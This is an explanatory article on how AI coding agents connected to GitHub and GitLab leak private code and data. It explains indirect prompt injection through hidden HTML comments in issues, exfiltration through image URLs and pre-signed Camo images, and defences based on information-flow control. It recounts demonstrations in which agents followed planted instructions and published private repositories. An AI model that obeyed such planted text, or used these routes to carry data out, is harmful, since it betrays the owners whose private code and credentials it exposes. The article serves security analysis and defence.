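# Data leakage through AI coding agents connected to code hosting platforms

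## How coding agents get access to repositories

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read and change source code. The model acts by calling tools that open files, run tests or post comments. Many of these agents work on code hosting platforms such as GitHub and GitLab, which store software projects together with the discussion around them. To do useful work there, an agent needs a credential, which often gives it access to private projects as well as public ones. The agent also reads text from strangers and writes in places that strangers can read. Data leakage here means that an agent puts private code, data or credentials where outsiders can see them.

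*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) argues that GitHub is probably where the largest number of privileged agents read the most untrusted text, so this section uses GitHub's rules as its example.

### Repositories and the people who write in them

The basic unit of storage is the repository, which holds a project's code, its files and each file's revision history, according to GitHub's *About repositories*. Anyone can see a public repository, but only people or teams with explicit access can see a private one. Companies can also have internal repositories, which all full members of the company's account can read, according to GitHub's *Manage your repository visibility, rules, and settings*. GitHub's *Setting repository visibility* states that when an owner makes an internal repository public, everyone can see the history and logs of its automated jobs as well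 as its files.

An issue is a post on a repository that reports a bug or requests a feature. According to GitHub's *Creating an issue*, anyone with read access can open one if the repository has issues enabled. Everyone has read access to a public repository, so in practice an account is enough. A pull request proposes merging a code change into the project. Outsiders usually prepare the change in a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, they don't need permission from the original project to change their own fork. Both issues and pull requests have comment threads.

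GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five levels of access, from read to admin. Read access is enough to open issues, send pull requests from forks and submit reviews, but pushing code to the repository or merging a pull request requires at least write access. A stranger therefore cannot change a project's code without a maintainer's consent, but can submit as much text as they like to the maintainer and the maintainer's software. Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request that GitHub users created between June and September 2026, about 95 million in total.

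Repository owners can limit who opens pull requests and issues. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced in February that owners could turn pull requests off or restrict them to collaborators, and GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) announced in June that they could also restrict who creates issues to collaborators. A project that relies on its users for bug reports loses those reports if it restricts issues this way.

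Maintainers write the README, the file that introduces a project, and visitors' agents read it, for instance when a developer asks an assistant to install a library. Nakibly and Babo point out that hostile text in a README therefore harms visitors, whereas in an issue it would harm the project.

### Three ways to connect an agent

Many developers run an agent on their own computer, inside a code editor or a terminal. Such an agent can reach GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which GitHub describes as an open standard for how applications share context with language models. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools, such as tools for reading an issue or opening a pull request. When the model calls a tool, the server sends a request to the platform and returns the answer as text. GitHub maintains an MCP server for its own platform. Developers can use a hosted copy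 or run the server on their own machine.

The server acts with the developer's access, within the permissions the developer approves or the token carries. To use the hosted copy, the developer either signs in through a browser and approves a set of permissions or supplies a personal token. The local copy requires a personal token. GitHub lets users choose the token's permissions, advising them to "enable the permissions that you feel comfortable granting your AI tools". According to GitHub (2026), the server handles missing permissions differently for each type of credential. With an older, "classic" token, it checks the token's permissions at startup and hides the tools that need more. With a newer, "fine-grained" token, it shows every tool, and the platform refuses calls that exceed the token's permissions. After a browser sign-in, the server can request further permissions as a tool needs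 them.

An agent on a developer's machine can also access repositories without an MCP server. Once the developer has logged in to GitHub's command-line program, gh, it keeps a token for later use. According to GitHub's *gh auth login*, the token is saved in the system's credential store or, if that fails, in a plain text file. An agent that can run shell commands can run gh, which will use that token.

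By default, Copilot CLI, GitHub's agent for the terminal, can reach only the files in and below the directory where the developer started it. GitHub's *Application card* states that the agent asks before it changes files or runs commands that may be dangerous, but that developers who let it work unattended will typically grant it full permissions. The directory limit applies to files on the disk and does not restrict what the developer's token can access on the platform.

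Other agents, such as GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, belong to the platform itself. A person assigns the Copilot agent an issue, and it works in a temporary environment on its own branch, then opens a draft pull request for a human to review. GitHub confines the agent to the repository where it is creating the pull request, even if its user can access others. By default, its GitHub tools use a token that can only read that repository, though administrators can substitute a broader one. GitHub says that only people with write access can start the agent and that it never receives comments from anyone else. The agent may still read text written by strangers, since a maintainer may assign it an issue that a stranger opened.

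In the remaining arrangement, an automated workflow starts the agent without anyone having to ask. An automated workflow is a job that the platform runs when a certain event occurs, such as someone opening an issue. On GitHub, these jobs run in a system called GitHub Actions. Projects use agents there to label new issues, find duplicate issues, review pull requests, and investigate failures in continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of each change. Nakibly and Babo observe that any account can trigger the events that start many of these agents, and that the agents in CI jobs have a shell and often an environment containing tokens and secrets.

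An agent in a workflow has whatever permissions the workflow's author gave the job. GitHub warns that running an ordinary coding agent as a step of a job often grants it more permission than the task requires. GitHub has a stake in the matter, because it gives this warning while introducing its own alternative, GitHub Agentic Workflows. That product starts the agent with read-only permissions and no repository secrets. On public repositories, it also shows the agent only text written by owners, members and collaborators, so a workflow that sorts bug reports from strangers has to turn that filter off. For the agent to read other repositories, the author must add a personal token that covers them.

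These arrangements overlap somewhat. For example, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent is a built-in assistant, but users can also set it to run automatically, on a schedule or in response to events.

### What each credential opens

An access token is a string of characters that software presents in place of a password. The platform checks whether the token allows a request, but has no way to check whether the request originated with the developer or with something the agent read. How much an agent can leak therefore depends a good deal on its token's permissions.

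| Credential | Repositories it opens | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | All of the owner's own, and all those in organizations that the owner can access | Until the expiry date, if the owner set one; GitHub deletes it after a year without use |
| Fine-grained personal access token | Selected repositories of one user or organization, plus read access to every public repository | Until the expiry date; no date at all is possible unless the organization forbids it |
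| App installation token | Every repository the installation covers, unless the request for the token names fewer | One hour |
| Workflow token (GITHUB_TOKEN) | The repository that contains the workflow | Until the job ends, and at most 6 hours on GitHub's machines or 24 on the project's own |

A personal access token lets a program act on its owner's behalf. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* states that a token can do what its owner can do, within the permissions the owner selected. On a classic token, those permissions, which GitHub calls scopes, limit the kinds of action but not which repositories the token can reach. So a developer who creates a classic token for work on one small public library, and includes the scope for repository contents, also gives the token access to every private repository the developer can access. The gh program requires at least that scope when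 a developer uses it with a classic token.

GitHub recommends fine-grained personal access tokens over classic ones where possible, but a fine-grained token cannot cover several organizations at once, or write to a public repository if the token's owner is not a member of the project. A volunteer who wants an agent to contribute to other people's open-source projects, and who connects it with a personal token, therefore needs a classic one. That token also gives the agent access to private code, although the task involves only public code. GitHub says it is working on removing these limitations.

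An app's token belongs to a GitHub App, an integration that an owner installs on some or all repositories and that acts under its own name. The app can limit a token to particular repositories when requesting it, but by default the token covers every repository in the installation. The workflow token is technically an app's token too, but GitHub creates a new one for each job and limits it to a single repository, so an agent that has only this token cannot access other private repositories.

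### Instructions and data in one stream of text

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. For example, the attacker might write an issue that someone else's agent later reads. The attack is called indirect because the attacker never types to the model themselves.

The weakness comes from how a language model takes its input. The model receives a sequence of tokens (here, the small pieces into which software cuts text) and produces more tokens, some of which the surrounding software interprets as tool calls. Before each step, the software assembles a new sequence containing the standing instructions from the agent's makers, descriptions of the tools, the developer's request, and everything the tools have returned so far, including the text of any issue the agent has read. Markers show where each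 part begins, and AI companies train their models to give some parts more authority than others. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the issue, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them, which the software does not enforce. Nakibly and Babo conclude that a model has no reliable mechanism for telling instructions from data.

Older software often solves this problem with a second channel. For example, a database can accept a command separately from the values a user typed into a form, so it never runs those values as a command. A language model has no such second channel.

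A developer cannot simply tell the agent to ignore every request in an issue, because an issue is usually a request. Someone wants a crash fixed and explains how to reproduce it, and the developer wants the agent to act on that explanation. The wording alone may not show whether a passage is hostile. Nakibly and Babo contrast a project that tells its own triage agent to skip an issue, which is configuration, with an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check, which is an attack. They therefore define an attack as text that tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests.

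When an agent follows instructions in text written by a stranger, it uses its own access to read a private repository that the stranger cannot read, and it does so on the stranger's behalf. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem.

A maintainer who looks at the issue first may still miss the planted text. People write issues, comments and READMEs in Markdown, which GitHub turns into a formatted page. Markdown can include HTML comments, which GitHub leaves out of the page. They have legitimate uses, such as telling the reporter what to fill in on an issue template. Most agents, however, receive the raw text, including the HTML comments that the maintainer doesn't see on the page. Nakibly and Babo describe other ways to hide text, including invisible Unicode characters and mathematical notation in the page's background colour.

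GitHub removes HTML comments before passing text to the Copilot cloud agent, so instructions hidden in them don't reach it, but visible text still does. An attacker may not need to hide instructions if the agent starts as soon as an issue opens, because it can finish before anyone sees the issue.

### What leaks, and why

The most obvious risk is that a repository's contents leak, including source code, documents and any customer records stored with the code. An agent can publish these in a comment, a pull request or a new public repository, and deleting the published material does not help much once a stranger has copied it.

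Unlike other leaked data, a leaked token lets whoever obtains it read and perhaps change whatever the token gives access to, without going through the agent. The risk therefore depends heavily on how long the token lasts. A workflow token stops working soon after the job ends, while a classic personal token with no expiry date works until somebody notices the leak and revokes it.

Agents also create by-products as they work, such as screenshots, logs and test results. The Copilot cloud agent, for instance, has a browser tool that can take screenshots of web pages. A screenshot of an internal application may show a customer's name and balance even if no private code has left the repository. A developer who has restricted access to the source files may not think to protect screenshots as well.

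Private material can leak because an outsider planted instructions or because the agent published it on its own initiative. For example, an agent that cannot attach an image to a private pull request might upload it to a public address and link to it, which completes the task but exposes the image. GitHub lists both causes among the risks of its Copilot cloud agent, which it says could leak sensitive information "either accidentally or due to malicious user input". A filter for hostile text can help only against malicious input, because accidental leaks involve no hostile text. A token that does not give the agent access to the private material protects it in both cases.

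In a hypothetical case, Ana maintains a public library for weather data and, under the same account, a private repository with a client's billing software. Her assistant uses an MCP server with a classic token. A stranger opens an issue on the weather library that looks like an ordinary bug report but contains an HTML comment with a request to include details of the maintainer's other projects in the fix. Ana tells her assistant to work through the open issues. It reads the report, including the comment that Ana cannot see on the page, and follows the request. It lists her repositories, reads the billing code, and opens a pull request on the weather library with parts of that code in the description. GitHub allows every step because Ana's token covers them all. The pull request is public, so the stranger then reads the code there. Nakibly and Babo note that researchers have demonstrated this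 kind of leak against an agent connected to the GitHub MCP server.

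## Why private access, untrusted text and public output together allow a leak

In the hypothetical case of Ana's assistant, the leak was possible because one agent could read private code, read a stranger's issue and open a public pull request. No software malfunctioned. Security researchers have described this problem in several ways, some of which lead to rules that software can enforce.

### The trifecta, the toxic flow and the confused deputy

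The best-known name for this combination, the "lethal trifecta", comes from the programmer Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Its three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison argues that an attacker can easily get an agent with all three to fetch private data and send it out. Three weeks earlier, he had pointed out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's MCP server provides all three in a single package.

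Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a way for data to leak, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. Vendors have mostly responded to reported attacks by blocking the specific route the data took, which does little to protect users who combine tools themselves. Willison also distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep rephrasing, and advises users to avoid combining private access, untrusted text and public output.

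The trifecta is a checklist of what an agent can access, whereas Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes what the agent does. The security company demonstrated a leak through GitHub's MCP server and called it a toxic agent flow, meaning a harmful sequence of tool calls triggered by an indirect prompt injection. According to Invariant Labs, such a flow can arise "even with fully trusted tools", so GitHub could not remove the weakness by patching its server. Snyk, which owns Invariant Labs, sorts tools by the part they can play, for instance "private data tools" and "public sink tools". It notes that an attacker could use public pull requests instead of issue tracker tickets, or a database instead of local files. Two months after the demonstration, Invariant Labs (2025) previewed a scanner that looks for such combinations of tools before anyone exploits them.

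Because a leak requires a sequence of steps, another possible defense is to interrupt that sequence. Invariant Labs proposed a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. The published version compares the repository's owner and name in each pair of calls and stops the agent if either differs.

The confused deputy is a much older idea. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for it to write debugging output to. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

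Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to tell the system which it was using. Checking for forbidden file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize their holder to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file could not supply one for it.

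An agent with a broad token is in much the same position as the compiler. It follows the instructions in the stranger's issue using the authority of Ana's token. Hardy's account explains why every permission check succeeds, which the trifecta does not. It also suggests that users should grant authority with each task. If Ana's request to work on the weather library came with a token for that library alone, the stranger could still name the billing repository, but the agent could not use the token to read it.

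The parallel is limited because a programmer could rewrite Hardy's compiler to use the right authority for each file, whereas a language model that holds several access tokens might still choose the wrong one after reading a planted instruction. Something outside the model therefore has to limit which token it can use.

### The rule in terms of information flow

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the data goes anywhere. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites work from 1976 for the basic idea. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give exact rules for agents. In the version that suits repositories, each item *x* has two labels:

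- R(*x*), the set of people who may read it;
- a trust label, either trusted or untrusted.

Material that draws on several items gets the strictest combination of their labels. Only people who may read all of the items may read the result, and a single untrusted item makes it untrusted. After an agent has read items *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the session's readers are therefore

R(session) = R(*x*₁) ∩ R(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ R(*x*ₙ).

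The software lets the agent write to a destination only if everyone who can see that destination has the right to see everything the session has read. This rule covers the whole session because the software cannot determine which inputs shaped a particular sentence of the model's output.

That check does not use the trust label. Costa and colleagues use the label in a separate rule, under which an agent may take a consequential action only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted. That rule blocks prompt injection, but it would be awkward for a public project because, if opening a pull request counts as consequential, an agent that has read a stranger's bug report cannot propose a fix.

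A looser rule permits a write if either the audience is allowed to read everything in the session or the session contains only trusted material. Researchers call this robust declassification. The owner's agent may release private material, but not under the influence of untrusted text. The rule refuses a write only when the agent has read both private and untrusted material in the session and the destination has readers who aren't allowed to see the private part. This is the lethal trifecta, expressed as a condition that a program can test. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* makes the same connection when it applies the method to the GitHub MCP attack.

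### One public and two private repositories

Suppose Ana has a second client. She now has the public weather library, the private billing repository, which she shares with Ben, and a private scheduling repository, which she shares with Chloe. Her token covers all of them. A stranger's issue on the weather library persuades her agent to make these calls:

| Tool call | Session label if the call goes ahead | One repository per session | Information-flow rule |
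|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue on the weather library | Everyone may read; untrusted | Allows | Allows |
| Read a file in the billing repository | Ana and Ben may read; untrusted | **Refuses** | Allows |
| Open a pull request on the weather library with the file's contents | No change | Not reached | **Refuses** |

The one-repository rule blocks the agent from reading the billing file, so the private code never enters the session. The information-flow rule lets the agent read the file but blocks the public pull request, because "everyone" is a larger group than Ana and Ben. The information-flow rule works only if the software checks every way the agent can send data out. If the agent can also make unchecked web requests, it may use them to send out the private code already in its context. The one-repository rule has a similar gap, since it covers only the repository tools on its list,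 and an agent with a shell might fetch the other repository with a command.

Both rules stop the stranger here, but they cost Ana different things:

| Legitimate task | One repository per session | Information-flow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in the weather library after reading a public issue there | Allows | Allows |
| Port a fix from the weather library to another public library | Forbids | Allows |
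| Read the public issue, then correct the billing code that uses the library | Forbids | Allows |
| Compare the two private repositories and report to Ana alone | Forbids | Allows |
| Copy a function from the billing repository to the scheduling repository | Forbids | Forbids, because Chloe may not read the billing code |
| Move a general-purpose fix from the billing code to the weather library | Forbids | Forbids |

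The one-repository rule can be applied without labels or knowledge of which repositories are private, but it forbids even work across two public projects. The information-flow rule permits much more, but it still forbids the last task, even though Ana wrote the fix herself and the fix may reveal nothing about her client. She would have to approve the release or do the task by hand.

Microsoft and GitHub have added experimental labels to GitHub's MCP server that mark content as either public and untrusted or private and trusted. These two labels don't stop an agent from working across private repositories, so it could copy Ben's code to a place where Chloe can read it. Labels that list who may read each piece of content would prevent that.

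GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a variant in which the agent has a fixed label. The agent may read a private repository only if its label already includes that repository, and may write only to places whose labels include everything in its own. Ana's agent could therefore read the private file only if its label included the billing repository, and in that case it could not write publicly, even before reading anything private. GitHub says its workflows track these secrecy labels but do not yet enforce them, so the feature does not prevent leaks between repositories.

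### Systems that enforce such rules

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents SAMOS, a system designed for a master's thesis at Brown University. SAMOS puts the check in a gateway that handles every tool call between the agent and its MCP servers. A developer or administrator gives each tool two confidentiality labels, each high or low, one for what it reads and one for what it writes. The gateway keeps a running confidentiality level for the session.

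In the GitHub case, SAMOS gives the session a low level when the agent reads the public issue, and the gateway then blocks the agent's attempt to open a private file. This is stricter than the information-flow rule above, which blocks an action only when private material is about to leave. With SAMOS, Ana's agent could not read a public issue and then correct the billing code, even though that work would publish nothing.

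The same GitHub tool can read both public and private files, so a fixed mark on the tool is not enough. Ntousakis suggests either that the tool report the confidentiality of each repository it opens or that developers split the tool into public and private versions. The experimental labels in GitHub's MCP server follow the first approach. The evidence for SAMOS is a single case study. Ntousakis gives no figures for the delay SAMOS adds or how many ordinary tasks it blocks, and acknowledges that somebody must set the marks by hand and that two levels may be too few.

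CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, changes the agent itself by dividing its work between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a short program that lays out the steps in advance. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and extracts or summarizes what the program needs, but cannot call tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, a special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these records against a policy at each tool call. An instruction in an issue can therefore change the text of a summary, but cannot add a new step such as "read the billing repository".

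*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, while its task performance stayed comparable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in performance when it tested five models on professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. When each agent used CaMeL, the rate of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The average success rate of a separate set of attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. The tests ran with CaMeL's data policies switched off, so these figures reflect only the separation of the plan from the data.

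In all the attacks that still succeeded, one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, and the second agent treated the text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues then added a separate channel for passing data between agents. After that, no attacks succeeded, but task completion fell by another 3.2 points on average. A coding setup in which one agent triages issues and another writes the fixes would need a similar channel.

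Fixing the steps in advance is difficult in coding because the right steps often depend on the content of the issue. FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues, lets the steps depend more on that content. It keeps untrusted results in variables hidden from the planning model, which can query a quarantined model for an answer of a fixed type, such as "yes" or "no", or one item from a list of permitted tasks. A stranger can still influence a yes-or-no answer but can hardly fit an instruction into it.

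Costa and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on AgentDojo with and without such devices. Without them, an agent that only tracked labels and obeyed the policies completed 37% of office tasks and 20% of tasks in the chat program Slack, down from 75% and 93% without the policies. FIDES completed 59% and 48% under the same policies. The researchers inspected the attacks by hand and found that none had succeeded against either agent with the policies in force.

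Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) report the newest measurements in *FLOWSH*. FLOWSH is a shell, a program that runs an agent's text commands, and it records which files and network addresses each command uses. It holds back file changes until it has checked them against the policy, and it checks network requests before they leave. It also stores labels with the files, so an agent cannot remove a label by saving private text and reading it back in a later session.

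Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol under the harsh assumption that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote once planted text reached it. None of 40 such attacks succeeded, even with nobody available to approve or deny actions, whereas all 51 succeeded with an unrestricted shell. FLOWSH took 17–34% more time and used 17–55% more tokens than the unrestricted shell.

The effect on useful work depended on which data a task needed. The tasks included sorting GitHub issues and fixing bugs. Without approvals, the agent completed all 24 runs of tasks that did not need both untrusted and confidential data, but only 6 of the 27 runs (22%) that needed both. When a simulated approver could permit individual actions, it completed 21 of those 27 (78%). The simulated approver never made a mistake. Real users may do worse, since they approve about 93% of permission requests from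 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to an Anthropic figure that Kim and colleagues cite.

### Leaks without an outsider, and labels that are too coarse

Removing any one element of the trifecta is enough to prevent an outsider from extracting private data, provided that the removal is complete. An agent that cannot read private data has none to publish, one that never reads a stranger's text gives the stranger no way to direct it, and one with no public output cannot publish what it reads. But an overlooked link or image can still carry data out, and a maintainer who pastes a customer's message into a private issue gives the agent a stranger's text labelled as trusted. Costa and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers only the direct movement of data, so someone who can watch which tools an agent calls may still infer a little about the data.

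Even without untrusted text, an agent can leak private data on its own initiative, for example by uploading a screenshot of a private page to a public address.

Robust declassification has the same weakness, because it lets a session with only trusted material publish anything. Microsoft's sample policy for chat messages, for example, allows a message from a trusted session even if some people in the channel aren't allowed to read its contents. The stricter rule, A ⊆ R(session), would catch the screenshot, as long as the software labels the image with the page it came from. Kim and colleagues say that FLOWSH can enforce the stricter rule, but they expect it to need more approvals and to complete fewer tasks without them. They measured the looser rule, so their figures probably understate how many approvals and unfinished tasks would result from protecting against an agent's own mistakes.

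A strict rule also depends on fine-grained labels. Labels accumulate as an agent works, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem (2026)* describes an extreme in which every item has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. If Ana's agent opens one billing file, the rule may bar it from answering public issues for the rest of the session, even when the answers have nothing to do with billing. FLOWSH gives everything from one network address the same label, so when a command contacts GitHub directly, a stranger's comment and a company's private code are labeled the same way.

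Finer labels would help, but they take effort to assign and computing time to track. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists the runtime overhead of existing methods as an open problem, along with the lack of principled ways to relax a label when that is safe. Ntousakis proposes using a separate agent in its own low-confidentiality session whenever work on private data requires something from a public source.

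## Demonstrations on assistants that a developer is using

In 2025, two security companies demonstrated such leaks on products that developers were already using. Invariant Labs tested an agent connected to GitHub's MCP server, and Legit Security tested GitLab Duo and GitHub Copilot Chat, the assistants built into the two platforms. In every case, a developer asked for something harmless, and the assistant followed instructions that someone else had planted in a public project. The agent using the MCP server published private information in a pull request. Duo and Copilot Chat leaked private data just by answering, because the developer's browser sent the data out when it displayed the answer.

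### The GitHub MCP server

Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs published their demonstration on 26 May 2025. They used a GitHub account with one public repository, a simple version of the game Pac-Man, and several private ones containing personal projects and sensitive information about the account's owner. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program for personal computers, through GitHub's MCP server. The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was then very new. The leak took four steps:

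1. The attacker opened an issue on the Pac-Man repository, as anyone with a GitHub account could have done. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the issue praised the project and asked for the README to say more about its author and to list the author's other repositories. It added that the author was not concerned about privacy.
2. The owner asked Claude to look at the open issues in the public repository.
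3. Claude went through the issues, came to the planted one, and used the MCP server to read the owner's private repositories.
4. Claude opened a pull request on the Pac-Man repository that added what it had found to the README.

The pull request named private repositories, including one called Jupiter Star, and disclosed the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. As heise online points out, anyone could read the proposed text, even though nobody had merged the pull request and the README was unchanged. Reviewing the change before merging it would therefore not have prevented the leak.

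Milanta and Beurer-Kellner call the planted text relatively simplistic and Claude 4 Opus "highly aligned", and conclude that a model's safety training is not enough protection. They also say that many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors miss this attack, but they do not name the detectors or give results. Claude 4 Opus is now an old model, so its failure is not evidence of how a current model would respond to the same issue.

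The article introduces the problem as a critical vulnerability in GitHub's server, but later states that the server's code has no flaw. The server returned a public issue, returned private files to someone entitled to read them, and opened a pull request that the access token allowed. The owner might have wanted any of these actions on another day, and the server had no way to detect that a stranger's issue had prompted them. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner therefore call the problem architectural, meaning that it comes from how the system combines a model, its tools and the user's permissions. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* also notes that everything in the demonstration worked as designed.

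According to Invariant Labs, the problem affects any agent that uses the server, whatever the model. The researchers tested only one program and one model, so they based this claim on reasoning about permissions, not on a comparison of agents. Invariant Labs also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sold software that monitors agents and restricts their tool calls, for instance to one repository per session. heise online also criticizes the Model Context Protocol for weak guidance on authentication and for putting session identifiers in web addresses, but the demonstration did not depend on either weakness.

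The owner could have stopped the leak, because Claude Desktop asks the user by default to confirm each tool call, and a request to read a private repository would have looked odd to someone who had asked only about a public one. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say, without giving figures, that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does. DevClass, which calls the example "contrived", adds that developers who use agents intensively grow tired of confirming, and that a confirmation protects them only if they check the details of the action. heise online says the attack assumes some recklessness by the user, but does not consider that assumption too far-fetched.

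### What GitHub changed in its server

GitHub has since added several protections to the server, although most of them would not have prevented this leak. In August 2025, GitHub began scanning its hosted server's tool calls on public repositories and blocking those that contain a secret such as a token or password. The scan is on by default, but GitHub warned when introducing it that it would not stop leaks of other data. A salary, a travel plan and a repository name do not look like credentials, so the scan would have let the demonstration's pull request through.

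In December, GitHub (2025) announced that the server now strips invisible characters, unsafe HTML and text hidden in code block markers from issues and pull requests before passing them to the model. This filter would not remove the text of Invariant Labs' issue, which was written in ordinary visible prose.

The same announcement introduced an optional "lockdown mode". On public repositories, it hides from the agent any text written by people who cannot push code to the repository. The server returns an error if the agent tries to open an issue from one of these outsiders, and it omits their comments when the agent reads a discussion. This comes closest to preventing the demonstrated attack, because it keeps the attacker's text from the model. However, GitHub names only tools that read an individual issue or pull request and its discussion. It does not mention the tool that lists a repository's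 issues, and the agent in the demonstration found the planted text while going through that list.

A developer had proposed a filter of this kind around the time of the demonstration. DevClass called the idea "interesting but crude" because it would also hide many useful contributions. The owner of the Pac-Man repository wanted help with issues that other people had opened, but in lockdown mode the agent could have worked only on issues opened by people with push access.

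### GitLab Duo and the image as a way out

Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published four days before Invariant Labs' article, described a leak that required no pull request. GitLab Duo is an assistant built into GitLab, and at the time it ran on Anthropic's Claude. Users can ask it about the page they are viewing or about a particular merge request, GitLab's name for a pull request. Duo can access whatever the user asking can access, including private code, without the user setting up a token.

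The researcher, Omer Mayraz, hid instructions in the descriptions of issues and merge requests, in comments, in commit messages and in source code. Duo responded to them in all of these places. Legit Security explains that Duo used the entire context of a page to give a helpful answer. The planted text could also make Duo recommend a malicious software package or describe a dangerous merge request as safe.

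Mayraz used the way browsers load images to get private code out. A web page usually contains only the addresses of its images, and the browser requests each image as it displays the page. An address can include extra text after the server's name, and whoever runs the server can read that text in the request. If an assistant's answer contains an image whose address includes private code, the browser sends the code to that server when it tries to show the image. The user does not have to click anything, and the assistant does not need a tool for sending messages. A link's address can also include private code, but the browser sends it only if the user clicks the link.

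Security researchers already knew this method well. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* (2024) described the same weakness in Copilot Chat for the code editor VS Code and listed earlier cases in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM. GitHub had fixed the VS Code version by blocking images from untrusted domains. Nearly a year later, Willison's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* called the Duo leak another example of a "classic" attack.

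GitLab did clean Duo's answers before displaying them, but Mayraz found two gaps:

- Duo's page displayed each answer line by line as it arrived. It converted the text into HTML, the code of web pages, before it had the whole answer, so it could treat a piece of HTML as part of the page when it should have shown it as plain text.
- The cleaning software, a widely used library called DOMPurify, removed the scripts that make most attacks of this type dangerous. By default it left images, forms and links in place, because ordinary pages need them.

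In the full demonstration, Mayraz hid instructions in the source code of a merge request on a public project. A user then asked Duo an ordinary question about the file. Duo fetched code changes from a merge request in a private project for an iPhone app, encoded them and put them in the address of an image. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent the code to Mayraz's server.

An extract that Willison quotes shows that the planted text included the address of the private merge request. Mayraz knew that address because the project was under his own account. An outsider would have had to learn or guess the project's name, but the rest of a GitLab address follows a simple pattern. The attacker in Invariant Labs' demonstration did not need this information because the agent could find the owner's repositories itself. Legit Security adds that the same technique could have exposed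 confidential issues, such as a private report of a newly discovered security hole, but does not report testing this.

Legit Security told GitLab about the problem on 12 February 2025. GitLab then changed Duo so that it no longer displays images, forms and similar elements that point to domains outside gitlab.com. Legit Security says GitLab confirmed that it had fixed both the HTML problem and the prompt injection, but it describes only the display fix. Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* reported that the bug was gone but the risk remained, and argued that the flaw had little to do with Duo being an AI product. That argument fits the display problem, since web developers have always had to clean text from strangers before showing it, but not the prompt injection, in which a language model followed instructions it found in somebody's source code.

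In November 2025, GitLab (2025) fixed another flaw in Duo. Someone with an account could leak information from confidential issues by hiding instructions in merge request comments. The affected versions included some released after the May disclosure, so planted text could evidently still lead Duo to disclose private material. GitLab does not explain how the information got out, so the flaw may or may not have involved displayed content.

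### CamoLeak and GitHub's image proxy

GitHub's website had a stronger defence than GitLab's against data leaks through images. In June 2025, Mayraz found a way around it in Copilot Chat, the site's assistant. Legit Security published the finding that October as *CamoLeak*, named after Camo, the service through which GitHub displays images from other websites.

Mayraz put the instructions in an HTML comment in a pull request's description, so they did not appear on the page. The usual notification to the repository's owner did not show them either. Mayraz then opened the page with a different account and asked Copilot to explain the pull request, and the instructions took effect for that account too. The attack could therefore affect any visitor who asked Copilot about the page, not just the project's maintainers, and Copilot would use that visitor's permissions.

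At first, Mayraz had Copilot read a private repository belonging to Legit Security, encode its contents and put them in the address of a link in its answer. This leaked the contents, but only if the user clicked the link.

An ordinary image would not have worked, because GitHub's content security policy, which lists the places from which a page may load material, blocks images from servers that GitHub does not own. To show outside images on project pages, GitHub replaces each image's address with one that leads to its proxy, Camo, and adds a cryptographic signature. Camo fetches an image only if the signature is valid. Copilot could not produce a signature, so it could not create a working address containing private code it had just read.

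Mayraz had GitHub sign a set of image addresses in advance, so the attack needed no new ones. He planted instructions for Copilot to encode the private text in its choice and order of images. Camo then requested those images from Mayraz's server, and he could work out the text from the sequence of requests. Each image was a single transparent pixel, so the user saw nothing unusual. GitHub's defence checked each address separately, and all were genuine. As with the MCP server, every step passed its check even though the sequence carried private data out.

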